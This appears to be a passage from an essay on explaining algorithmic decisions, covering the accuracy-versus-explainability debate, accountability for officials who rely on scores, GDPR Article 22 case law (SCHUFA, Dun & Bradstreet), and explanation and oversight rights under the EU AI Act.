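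In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that decision-makers who cite gaming or trade secrets as reasons for secrecy may be hiding self-serving behaviour. They would make the duty to disclose depend on how accurate an algorithm's proxies are and what pattern its errors follow. Under this approach, a bank could not refuse to explain a score just by saying that somebody might game it.

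The objection from accuracy is the most serious in medicine, where a patient gains more from a correct diagnosis than from an explanation of a wrong one. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that plausible theories about why a treatment should work have misled them. He therefore gives more weight to careful tests of a program's accuracy than to explanations.

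*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries that considered AI in health care, recruitment and criminal justice. Jurors thought a more accurate system was fairer than a more explainable one in health care and recruitment, but less fair in criminal justice. They also weighed concerns other than fairness, and overall they favoured accuracy only in health care. Even when they accepted less explainable decisions about kidney transplants, they expected doctors to tell patients the decision and answer their questions.

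Defenders of explanation can also argue that accuracy should be measured after appeals. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants who would repay, an opaque program refuses 80 and a readable one refuses 100. If the explanations help more than 20 of those 100 get their refusals reversed, the readable program ends up refusing fewer applicants who would repay. This benefit could be lost if the bank also reversed too many refusals of people who would default. The argument is weaker for an emergency diagnosis, where an appeal would come too late.

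Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes useful but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. *Justifiability and AI* suggests distinguishing between kinds of decision. Someone who is denied scarce medical care may have a strong claim to a justification, but justifying every prediction in automated share trading would make little sense. For decisions in between, an organisation could give a justification on request. Vredenburgh also lets the content of the right vary with the stakes, so the practical disagreement with Karlan and Kugelberg may be smaller than the titles suggest.

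### Can the official answer for the decision?

The applicant may want somebody to answer for the refusal as well as explain it. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* argues that responsible people need to know what they are doing and be able to give reasons to those they affect. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines a bank as accountable to the applicant only if it must justify its conduct to her and may also face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate.

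An officer who followed an opaque program can still give some reasons. She can say that the program has a good record with similar applicants, that she checked the figures and that she saw nothing it was likely to have missed. These reasons can justify her decision to rely on the program, as the reliabilists argue. But she cannot say whether the hospital stay counted against the applicant, so she cannot fully answer for the refusal.

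The bank is responsible for the rest, because it chose a program its staff could not explain. Its share is larger if it also gave the officer too little time to check the recommendation or made overriding it risky for her. If the bank could blame her for every mistake, requiring her signature would protect the bank without giving the applicant a better decision.

Language models make it easy to produce the missing reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) warns that AI could give overworked officials recommendations, complete with reasons, to rubber-stamp, and asks whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. Suppose a letter says that a man lost his benefit because he missed an interview, and he proves that he attended. An official who had checked that reason and relied on it would have to reconsider. If she would instead uphold the decision and ask the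 model for another reason, the letter did not tell him why he lost his benefit.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. *Owning Decisions* lists several possible purposes of Article 22, including preventing errors and discrimination, preserving human responsibility and protecting dignity.

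The word "solely" seems to exclude recommendations, since a person makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

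In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would then have no duty to give the applicant the information it held, and the bank might have that duty without having the information.

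The score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders use it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could therefore count as a decision when one lender uses it and not when another does. A court may find it hard to tell whether a lender relied on a score, because the lender could have reached the same decision without it. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, but its officers would have refused 80% of them without seeing the scores. The scores then changed far fewer than 95% of these decisions. A bank could also approve a few low-scoring applicants to make its officers look independent, without considering anyone more carefully.

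The ruling was about a score that one company supplies to another. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker if a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank then both holds the information and makes the final decision.

### What the company has to explain

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15 also lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

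The judges held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the agency actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and to contest the decision. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it gave her for each factor, and a list of other scores so that she could check its account. The judges ruled that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

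A counterfactual explanation like the one described earlier might therefore be enough for the loan applicant. It would help her look for errors and plan, but not tell her why the bank thinks debt matters or whether its rule is fair. The legal right is narrower than the one Vredenburgh defends.

A company cannot refuse to disclose information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU also held that Austria could not have a general rule denying access whenever access would reveal a business secret.

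### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions that people make with an algorithm's help. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and interpret and override its output, and they must stay aware of automation bias. But the flight simulator experiments showed that being aware of a bias does not reliably remove it.

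Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so a loan applicant could use Article 86 even if an officer had considered the score carefully. The right covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, but generally not AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

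The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether people can rely on it before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the main rules for those systems do not yet apply.

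Once Article 86 applies, a bank will have to explain what part the score played in a refusal. The officer may not know this herself. If she saw the score before she read the application, she cannot easily tell what she would have decided without it.
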